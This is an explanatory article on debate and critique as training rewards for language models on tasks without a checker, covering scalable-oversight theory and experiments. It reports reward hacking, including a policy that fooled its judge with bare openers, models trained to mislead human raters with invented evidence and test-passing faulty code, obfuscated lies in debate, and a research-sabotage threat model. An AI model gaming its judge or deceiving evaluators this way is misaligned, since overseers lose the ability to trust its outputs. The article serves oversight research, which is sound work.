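# Debate and critique as training reward for tasks without a checker

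## What is a task without a checker, and what could a model gain from training on one?

Debate and critique are two ways to produce a training reward for a language model on tasks that no program or answer key can grade, such as drafting an essay or planning a research project. Researchers call these tasks *non-verifiable*. In both methods, a model examines an answer, and a judge's verdict on the outcome becomes the reward. The methods matter because much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from training on answers that a computer can check, and a large share of what people want from language models can't be checked that way.

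### Where a reward comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and after many attempts it heats the room when the room is cold. The rule that turns a prompt into text is called the *policy*, and here it is the language model. The policy writes several outputs for one prompt, each output receives a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The reward is usually one number for the whole response,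 so it doesn't show which sentence earned it.

The reward can come from people who compare pairs of outputs. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions score the policy's outputs. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT this way. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's judgement instead. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) classes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles, as RLAIF. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces human or model judgement. It compares the final answer with a key, or runs the code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. When the score comes from a person's or model's verdict, that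 person or model is called the *judge*.

Each of these rewards only approximates what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true value of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $r^*(x,y)$ and the reward used in training as $\tilde r(x,y)$. Training optimizes only $\tilde r$. Wherever the two differ, the policy can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task better, which is called *reward hacking*. Human raters tend to favour a confident tone and tidy formatting, and a judge model misses some kinds of errors. Even an answer key gives full reward to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

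In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) accidentally found an extreme case of a model fooling its judge. They were training the model on questions with known answers, and a second model judged each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Partway through, the model being trained stopped solving the questions and wrote little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The judge made this mistake despite having the right answer, which a judge on a non-verifiable task lacks. The researchers then trained new judges on 20,000 truncated responses labelled as wrong, and these judges accepted almost none of the empty openers. But this fix relied on already knowing what kind of response fooled the judge.

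### Why so many tasks have no checker

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real language-model use involves open-ended writing such as fiction, advice, brainstorming and explanation. A short story, for example, has no reference answer. Two good stories on the same prompt may share nothing, and competent readers disagree about which is better.

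Research design is hard for a different reason. A proposal may turn out to be right or wrong, but until someone carries out the project there is only expert opinion, which is too noisy to serve as an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above a coin toss. Agreement reached 68% after they had discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgements they held with strong confidence. Some of the disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The final benchmark of 92 pairs kept only proposals with clearly different scores. On those pairs, estimated human agreement was 77%, and the best model in the August 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Fable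 5, matched the labels 60% of the time.

Long agent runs, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor, are hard to check mostly because they take so long to read. A single attempt can reach millions of tokens (word fragments), as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from a Google DeepMind team. Nobody can read that much at the speed training requires, even if a patient reader would eventually find the mistake.

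They also argue that nearly every task is partly of this kind, with one part that a program can mark and another that somebody has to judge. Tests can confirm that a program runs, but not that another engineer could maintain it or that it solves the problem the user had in mind. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that in mathematics, developers may also want to reward style, consistency or the length of the reasoning.

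The usual way to score the remainder is with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model applies. There is decent reason to expect this to work, since judging is often easier than producing. Motwani and colleagues tested the idea on fiction by having a small model write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and pick its favourite. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the favourite to a single unselected story more than half the time, even when the small model chose between only two, and the margin grew with the number of stories. The small model could therefore recognise better work than it reliably wrote. But when they trained it on a fixed rubric, its reward quickly climbed almost to the maximum while the share of its stories that beat the original model's did not consistently improve.

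### Debate and critique, in training and at answering time

Debate and critique aim to help a judge evaluate answers better than a fixed checklist can. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through *debate*, in which two models argue before a judge and each earns its reward by winning. In one common form, a *proposer* gives an answer and a *critic* attacks it, in the hope that the judge will recognise flaws it would have missed without the critic.

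In *critique and revision*, a model comments on a draft, and the same model or another rewrites the draft using the comments. The training signal is either the rewrite, which the policy learns to imitate, or a measure of how much the rewrite improves on the draft.

Developers can also use either procedure at answering time. Two copies of a finished model might debate a user's question before the user sees a reply, which takes extra computation on every question and leaves the model unchanged. In training, the arguments take place before release and change the model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment and discard the critic, the judge and any later turns. Evidence that a debate helps a judge choose between two answers doesn't establish that thousands of rounds of training would produce a proposer that writes better answers, because during training both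 players also learn what the judge falls for.

### Testing with hidden answers

If a model is trained to write research plans and its reward rises, the plans may have improved, or the model may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The reward alone doesn't show which. Most researchers therefore begin with tasks whose answers they know and keep those answers out of the reward. For example, the judge sees a mathematics problem and a proposed solution but not the answer key, which the researchers use separately to measure the model's accuracy during training. If reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the model is hacking the judge. This design can be called a *hidden-label test*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the DeepMind post, used it on competition-style mathematics with a judge weaker than the model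 being trained. Training a comparison model on the same problems by RLVR gives a rough upper limit on what a perfect judge could have achieved.

The hidden-label test is based on "sandwiching", which Cotra suggested in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues formalised a year later. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes sandwiching as a setup in which a non-expert supervises a model capable of the task and an expert evaluates the results. The gap between the model's performance under the non-expert and under the expert measures how well the supervision worked. The hidden-label test replaces the non-expert with a weak judge model and the expert with an answer key.

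How far such a success carries over to other tasks is uncertain. A critic of a mathematical solution can point to a faulty line, and the judge can redo that line. An essay or a policy recommendation often has no single line to check, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge model may find it much harder there to tell sound arguments from plausible ones. Their accuracy figure also covers only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning counts as a success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that for a method to be useful on the real task, performance in training has to reliably predict performance on that task, and has to keep doing so after deployment. It also says it is unclear whether debate and related proposals work on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

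The answers can also leak in through the researchers. The policy never trains on the answer key, but the researchers can see the accuracy curve and use it to decide which settings to keep and when to stop. A team training on research plans would have no such curve. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a more powerful judge, held out of training, might substitute for the ground truth. It would catch the weaker judge's errors, except those it shares. Because judging is comparatively easy in mathematics, a failure there is probably more informative about non-verifiable tasks than a success.

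### What can change when the reward goes up

*Task capability* is how often the proposer, working alone, gives a right or good answer. Accuracy in a hidden-label test measures this.

*Honesty* means that a model's assertions match its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures it by asking a model about a fact several times in neutral terms, to establish its belief, and then again in a situation that rewards a false statement. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, so a well-informed model can still be dishonest. Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the result is enough to show that a model's honesty can't be inferred from its accuracy score.

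*Checkability* is how well a weaker judge, or a person with limited time, can tell a model's good outputs from its bad ones. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) splits it into two conditions. *Completeness* requires the model to produce correct solutions and the checker to accept them. *Soundness* requires the checker to reject every incorrect solution, including one written to deceive it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) argues that the first condition also measures capability, because it requires the model to be right every time. Its own version requires the checker to accept only those solutions that are correct, without requiring the model to always produce them. This definition is more useful here because a model that is often wrong can still be easy to check.

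The fourth possibility is that the model becomes more *persuasive*, so the judge accepts its outputs more often, whether or not they are right. This can be mistaken for any of the other three gains, because a persuasive answer seems correct, candid and easy to follow.

An invented example shows how they differ. A model inspects 100 building plans and reports whether each meets the fire code. An engineer has ten minutes per report to accept or reject the model's verdict. Each report also lists the stairways the model measured. That list is false in half of the reports, though the model gives the true list when someone asks it plainly. Each table row after the first changes only one property.

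| Version of the model | Right verdicts | Reports true about the measuring | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 50 | 42 of 70 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 54 |
| More capable | 80 | 50 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 56 |
| More honest | 70 | 90 | 42 of 70 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 54 |
| More checkable | 70 | 50 | 49 of 70 (70%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 54 |
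| More persuasive | 70 | 50 | 56 of 70 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 74 |

If the engineer's approval were the reward, ten more correct verdicts would raise it by 2, smoother prose would raise it by 20, and the gains in honesty and checkability would not change it.

Something close to the last row has happened with real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on rewards that imitated human approval, then gave people up to three minutes to mark an answer about a long passage and up to ten to mark a program. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward, and by 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. In one reading experiment, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of its answers before and 65% after. The evaluators also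 made more mistakes overall, so checkability fell as persuasiveness rose. The trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers, and they wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests.

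## How does a debate become a training reward, and why should the truthful side win?

In debate training, the reward comes from the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues trained this way on mathematics problems, and one step went as follows.

### One training step

The proposer receives a question, reasons in a section that neither the critic nor the judge can see, and then writes a visible solution ending in a final answer. The critic reads the question and the visible solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In a longer version of the game, the proposer then writes a rebuttal, also with a word limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides, eight times independently, whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, $r$, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. If six of the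 eight votes go to the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. A single vote could only give 1 or 0, so averaging distinguishes a solution that almost convinces the judge from one that doesn't come close.

Penalties then adjust these rewards. A player that breaks the required format for its private reasoning receives −1 instead of its reward, and a critique or rebuttal over the word limit loses points in proportion to the excess. Without the limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. However, a subtle error may take more than the allowed 150 words to explain.

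The proposer and the critic are the same model with different prompts. Two separate models would need twice the memory. Sharing one model also keeps the players about equally strong. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a much stronger proposer could tell lies that its critic can't refute. But what the model learns in one role may interfere with the other.

The verdict comes only at the end of a debate, so training needs a way to assign credit to individual turns. Kenton and colleagues train one turn at a time. For each question, the program picks a turn at random, generates everything before it once, and keeps that text fixed. The model then writes several alternatives for the chosen turn, and the debate continues from each one to its own verdict. Training updates the weights using only these alternatives. Because the turn is chosen at random, each role gets about half of the training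 in the version without a rebuttal.

Their rule for the final update is proprietary. A common rule subtracts from each reward the average for all the alternatives for the same turn of the same question. The model becomes more likely to write the alternatives that end up above zero and less likely to write those below.

### Four proposals to one question

Suppose the program has chosen the proposal turn, and the model writes four solutions to one problem. Each solution receives one critique, and the judge votes eight times on each exchange. These numbers are invented.

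| Proposal | Final answer | Votes for proposer | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward | Proposer's reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.125 |
| B | wrong | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | +0.25 |
| C | wrong | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| D | right | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The training program doesn't receive the second column, so it strengthens B most, although B is wrong, and does nothing for D, which is right and won most of its votes. Suppose instead that the critic had spotted B's mistake and B had received only two votes. The average would fall from 0.625 to about 0.47. B would drop to −0.22, while A would rise to +0.28 and D to +0.16, although the votes on A and D haven't changed. With that one accurate critique, training would weaken B and strengthen both right answers.

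Training the critic works the same way, with the proposal held fixed. If four critiques of B leave the proposer with 7, 7, 5 and 1 votes, the critic's rewards are 0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.875. Subtracting their average of 0.375 gives −0.25, −0.25, 0 and +0.5, so the model shifts towards the fourth critique.

Averaging the two roles together would distort both updates. In the table, the proposals average 0.625 and the critiques 0.375, so a joint average would be 0.5. D would then gain 0.125 just because it is a proposal. Averaging across questions would similarly favour whatever the model wrote on easy questions.

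### Choices in the rules

In the 2018 version of debate, two players each name an answer and then argue. This suits a judge who can rank two options but can't say whether either is good enough. However, two copies of one model will often give the same answer, which leaves them little to dispute. A single proposal with a critic always produces a dispute, even when the answer doesn't warrant one. Kenton and colleagues tried comparison without debate by showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw a single solution, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This is evidence against using comparison alone, but they didn't test a debate between two proposals.

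Some earlier experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. Assigning sides guarantees disagreement and shows directly whether the truthful side has an advantage. But a debater that is given its answer can't learn to choose better ones, and it gets practice defending falsehoods. Irving and colleagues let both players choose what to argue, even if they choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. The game of Kenton and colleagues falls in between, because the proposer chooses its answer freely but the critic gets more reward when the judge rejects that answer, even if the answer is correct.

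The order of speaking matters because nobody can answer the last speaker. A critic who speaks last can make a false accusation that the proposer has no chance to correct, and a proposer who speaks last can make false claims that the critic cannot challenge. Irving and colleagues suggested having both players speak at once, running each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side a handicap in points, as Go players do. An extra turn may also add little. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates on code and logic problems without training the debaters. They found that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and that rebuttals made the verdicts neither better nor worse. Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge, though it helped a judge they had deliberately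 weakened.

The critic can also stay frozen while the proposer trains. A frozen critic can't learn new ways to manipulate the judge, but the proposer can learn what the critic overlooks. When both train, each faces a steadily harder opponent, which is how programs reached superhuman strength at Go. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a frozen critic worked no better than using none. Irving and colleagues described a risk of training both. Once both players are honest, the critic has no lies to practise on and may forget how to expose them, and then lying earns reward again. Continuing to train against some older opponents can help prevent this cycle.

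### Why a lie should lose

None of these rewards depends directly on whether an answer is true, so training can favour true answers only if they are easier to defend in front of this judge. The central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They said that only experiment could show whether this holds in a given setting, but they had reason to expect it. A false answer to a large question must be wrong at some specific point, and a capable opponent can narrow the dispute until the judge sees the error.

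Counting primes is a simple example. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose the proposer says there are seven. It must also say how many are below 8. If it truthfully says four, it is claiming three from 8 to 15, where there are only two, so the critic picks that half. The proposer splits the range again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the critic picks the second group. After two more splits, the false count has been reduced to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that one claim. For a range of a trillion numbers, about 40 splits would be enough.

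Irving and colleagues generalised this with a result from complexity theory. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If a player may offer a solution for the judge to check, the class grows to NP, and each further reply can extend it again. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

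In the proof, the question becomes whether there is a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which the judge says yes. One player chooses the statements and the other chooses the replies, so the first player can force a win exactly when the true answer is yes.

The theorem assumes players with unlimited computing power who always make the best choice, and a judge who never misjudges a finished debate. It doesn't show that training would find such play, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. A solution followed by one critique can also settle fewer kinds of problems than a longer debate, because the critic has only one statement in which to lead the judge to the error. The argument is weaker still in the DeepMind experiment, where the judge is instructed to rule on the final answer and not on the reasoning. Exposing a false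 step may not settle that debate, because the answer could still be right, and the judge then has to work out alone whether it is.

The 2018 paper also reported one small experiment, in which a judge network had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the games. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest player's share fell to 74.4%. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, and neither could fake a pixel. The experiment therefore covers only lies that rely on selecting true evidence, whereas a language model can also invent evidence.

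### Lies that nobody can locate

The prime-counting game works because the critic can recount each half and see which one is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people in which the liar could take this advantage away.

They illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest player claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest player knows that at least one of these two supporting claims is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies, and finding that out takes an impractical amount of computation for a number this large. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every range the judge inspects contains no factors.

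This is an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a few fatal flaws that neither player can find. A judge could learn to distrust the factoring trick because it looks quite unlike an honest proof, but the physics questions in the human debates were more troubling. For every question they had been studying, Barnes and Christiano could build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the liar either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments were long too. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident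 about a single step to side with the honest player.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can only establish arguments in which random checking would find any fatal flaw, either because the argument is short or because it takes many flaws to overturn it. They thought many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the critic's job. The proposer, called the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, without finding the false one. The task of locating an error passes to the prover, which must pick a probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate then moves on to that subclaim.

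The scoring works as follows. Suppose the estimator has given a claim the probability $p$. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each combination of answers to them. The program draws one combination at random from those probabilities and sets $o$ to 1 if it supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The prover receives

$$s\,(o-p)$$

times a weight that grows each round, where $s$ is +1 if the prover said that $p$ was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator receives the negative of this amount. In the last round a human judgement replaces the random draw. The prover therefore profits by predicting where the estimator contradicts itself or the human. It also gets a small payment at the start if its answer matches a draw from the estimator's first estimate.

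In the factoring example, suppose the prover divides the possible factors into four ranges, one of which contains a factor. The estimator can assume that exactly one range contains a factor, with each range equally likely. This is consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime, and it gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 75%. A prover that can't find the factor gains nothing on average by betting that 75% is too low. If the next round revealed the truth, the prover would win 0.25 three times in four and lose 0.75 one time in four.

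Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power limits the prover's average payoff to roughly an amount proportional to how often its answers are right. Second, a prover that answers correctly and can answer all of its own subclaims can secure a positive payoff against any estimator, if its argument is stable. An argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. A proof that fails if any of its 100 steps is wrong has a $\rho$ of 100. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has a $\rho$ of 4, because overturning it takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies.

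But a true answer also loses when the prover has only a fragile argument for it, because this case and obfuscation are handled the same way under the rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable for fuzzy human judgements, where a conclusion that depends on every detail is suspect anyway. Stability also affects how many debates training needs. With ten rounds of four subclaims, a critic choosing at random would need about a million debates to hit a single flaw once. If $\rho$ is 2, training needs on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal.

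The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Nobody could run the procedure that constructs it, because every step uses the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The estimator's computation also grows at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a round. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees instead of average-case ones, but it covers the same class of stable problems.

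### What training has to achieve

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI research agent inside an AI company, where the danger is that the agent sabotages research by, for example, producing false results. Their argument assumes that:

- training has reached a point where neither player could do much better, and the model hasn't avoided winning strategies to stop training from reinforcing them;
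- the rules don't let obfuscated arguments win;
- small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion;
- the human judgements that end the debates, and the model that imitates them, contain no large systematic errors;
- debate training continues during deployment, so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift;
- a small share of wrong answers can't cause serious harm.

Buhl and colleagues thought nobody could yet make a strong case of this kind. They had no reliable way to establish the first assumption, and they expected the human judgements to be one of the hardest parts. They also define honesty as giving correct answers, which is closer to task capability than to honesty in the usual sense. A debate rewards an agent for convincing the judge that an answer is right, and a sincere mistake can lose just as a lie can. Even if every assumption held, the argument would show only that the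 agent is usually right, not what it does when its beliefs are wrong.

These arguments mostly describe good play once the players know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) asked how the players would learn how the judge decides. In their model, yes-or-no questions arrive one at a time. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they see its verdicts but never the true answers. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives while learning.

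How often the proposer is wrong can depend on what the critic minimises. Suppose the same question keeps coming up and the proposer has two arguments available. The first forces the correct verdict whatever the critic replies. With the second, the critic's reply decides the verdict. A critic that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer any reply, because a proposer using the first argument would beat it every time. It might therefore always give the reply that lets the second argument win. One time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, wins, and never switches, so on average it is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds. If the critic instead minimises its *regret*, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long the game lasts.

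This is probably less of a problem in practice than it looks. A critic that trains against an actual proposer gets more reward for every objection that works. Subtracting the average reward over several critiques of the same proposal also cancels any loss that no critique could have prevented, much as regret does.

Lechner and colleagues also found a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, even with the better goal, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers consider cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters both have the goal of learning the right answer, which is the goal that training is meant to produce. Irving and colleagues had considered and rejected rewarding both players for honesty, because two players who share a reward could agree on the same lie.

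Their result on judge errors is the most worrying of the three. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues construct cases where $k$ wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the learner's error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels. Buhl and colleagues expected random judging errors to average out over training and worried only about systematic ones. The new theorem doesn't refute this expectation, because it shows that bad cases exist, not that language-model judges are among them. But it does mean that the expectation needs its own evidence.

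### Where the dispute has to end

Every version of the argument needs the dispute to reach something the judge can assess. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a tree of subproblems in which the debate follows only one path, ending at a subproblem a human can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from programming. A proposer submits a large code change, and the critic objects that one function returns the wrong value. The two sides find that the function calls an outside library, then disagree about what that library does, and finally about which version is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

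Other disputes depend on a preference. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one player recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can check the passport claims, but whether Bali is better than Alaska depends on what the traveller likes. The debate can still help by raising objections the traveller hadn't thought of, but the "right" answer is then whatever the traveller would choose after hearing them.

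The same is true of the prover-estimator theorems, which build up the correct answer from human judgements. They could apply to a panel's taste in short stories as well as to library versions, provided the panel's judgements stay fixed and the reasoning built on them is stable. A different panel would change the correct answers. Training a writer through debates before a single judge model would, at best, teach the writer what the judge prefers given the objections raised. If the judge is biased toward confident prose, there is nothing outside the debate to show that this is an error. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgements from their safety case.

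Barnes and Christiano had their debaters argue over which of two answers was better, because whether a claim is true can be ambiguous. The judge can answer that question, but its answer still isn't a fact. Irving and colleagues suggested asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the verdict is still changing back and forth at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question, and the reward depends largely on who spoke last.

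Many non-verifiable tasks involve both factual disputes and matters of opinion. For example, a critic of a research plan might show that an experiment needs data nobody has collected, and a judge can check that. But if the two sides disagree about whether the question is worth two years of work, the debate may end in an opinion. In that case, the claim that lies are hard to defend gives no reason to expect the better plan to win.

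## When does hearing a critic make the judge's reward more accurate?

When a dispute comes down to something the judge can check, the judge still has to check it correctly. If hearing a critic doesn't make its verdicts more accurate, training on those verdicts has no obvious advantage over plain RLAIF. Researchers can measure the critic's effect on accuracy without training anything. They ask a judge to rule on answers known to be right or wrong, with and without a critic, and count the errors in each case.

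In early experiments, debate's effect on the judge's accuracy depended on what the judge could see. When Khan and colleagues (2024) let only the debaters read a story, debate produced more accurate verdicts than *consultancy*, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) reported weak or mixed gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Training usually resembles the second case, because a judge of an essay or a program has the whole text and needs help evaluating it. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines how far debate can help people or weak models supervise stronger ones.

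### Five pairings on code and puzzles

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published detailed measurements from experiments in which the judge could see everything except the answer key. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer judged.

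The proposer wrote an answer, the critic decided whether it agreed, and both then argued for two rounds. The baseline was *open consultancy*, in which the proposer defended the same answer and nobody contradicted it. "Open" means the proposer chose its own answer. Some earlier studies assigned the proposer an answer that was often wrong, which understated how well consultancy can work. Because the critic was free to agree, it had no reason to attack a right answer. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' training runs does have a reason, since it gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the proposer.

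Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves almost everything. The first half of the score concerns approvals:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of right answers the judge approves, $FP$ the number of wrong answers it approves, and $FN$ the number of right answers it rejects. The second score applies the same formula to rejections, counting a rejected wrong answer as a success, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 60%, but its two scores are 0.75 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

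| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Debate minus consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own check (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
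| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although with so few puzzles the true gain for the Opus pairing could be anywhere from about 6 to 26 points. The last two are not significant, but the data don't rule out a real gain of 3 to 5 points.

In the three successful pairings, debate reduced false approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy and left false rejections roughly unchanged. False approvals are the worse error when the verdict is used as a reward, because they reinforce wrong answers, while false rejections only withhold credit from right ones. The critic gave the judge something specific to check. On a puzzle, this might be an example grid that the proposer's rule failed to reproduce, and on a programming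 problem, an input that broke the code.

Extra argument alone didn't help. Adding a second consultant to defend a separate answer made no detectable difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller pairing's score by 5.6 points. Rebuttals didn't help either. In the three successful pairings, judges who read the full debate agreed with judges who read only the critic's opening on 94% to 99% of verdicts.

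Macro-F1 favours debate here because consultancy pushes judges towards approval, and the metric gives a lower score to a judge that guesses mostly one way. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that approves at random half the time scores about 0.49, while one that approves at random 90% of the time scores 0.44. This bias could account for some of debate's advantage, though the team later calculated that it explained only about one of the 14 points for the larger Qwen pairing. The three gains in plain accuracy were smaller but still substantial, at 7.6 points for Qwen, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus.

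### How much depends on the comparison

Debate can beat consultancy because debate works well or because consultancy works badly. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the larger Qwen pairing by changing the judge and its instructions. They had originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and devise its own test of the answer. A simpler prompt cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. Keeping the original prompt but using a judge as large as the debaters cut it to 3.3, and making both changes cut it to 1.9, which is not distinguishable from zero. Debate's score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while consultancy's rose from 0.69 to 0.82.

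So 14 points overestimates what a critic adds there, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more robust figure. The skeptical instructions had sometimes backfired. In some debates where both players correctly accepted the answer, the judge made up a counterexample, got the arithmetic wrong and rejected the answer. But the gpt-oss judge did worse with simpler instructions, partly because it more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format.

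For training, the more useful comparison is with a judge that sees only the answer, since an ordinary RLAIF judge doesn't see the proposer's defense. Adding one critique to the answer raised macro-F1 by 18.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 17.7 for Gemini and 14.0 for Opus. The approval rate for wrong answers fell by 35.0 percentage points with the Qwen judge and 20.5 with the Gemini judge, but rose by 8.5 with the Opus judge. The Opus judge had been too harsh without the critique, and its approval rate for right answers rose by 33.3 points. Its verdicts were better overall, but a reward based on them would also have reinforced more wrong answers.

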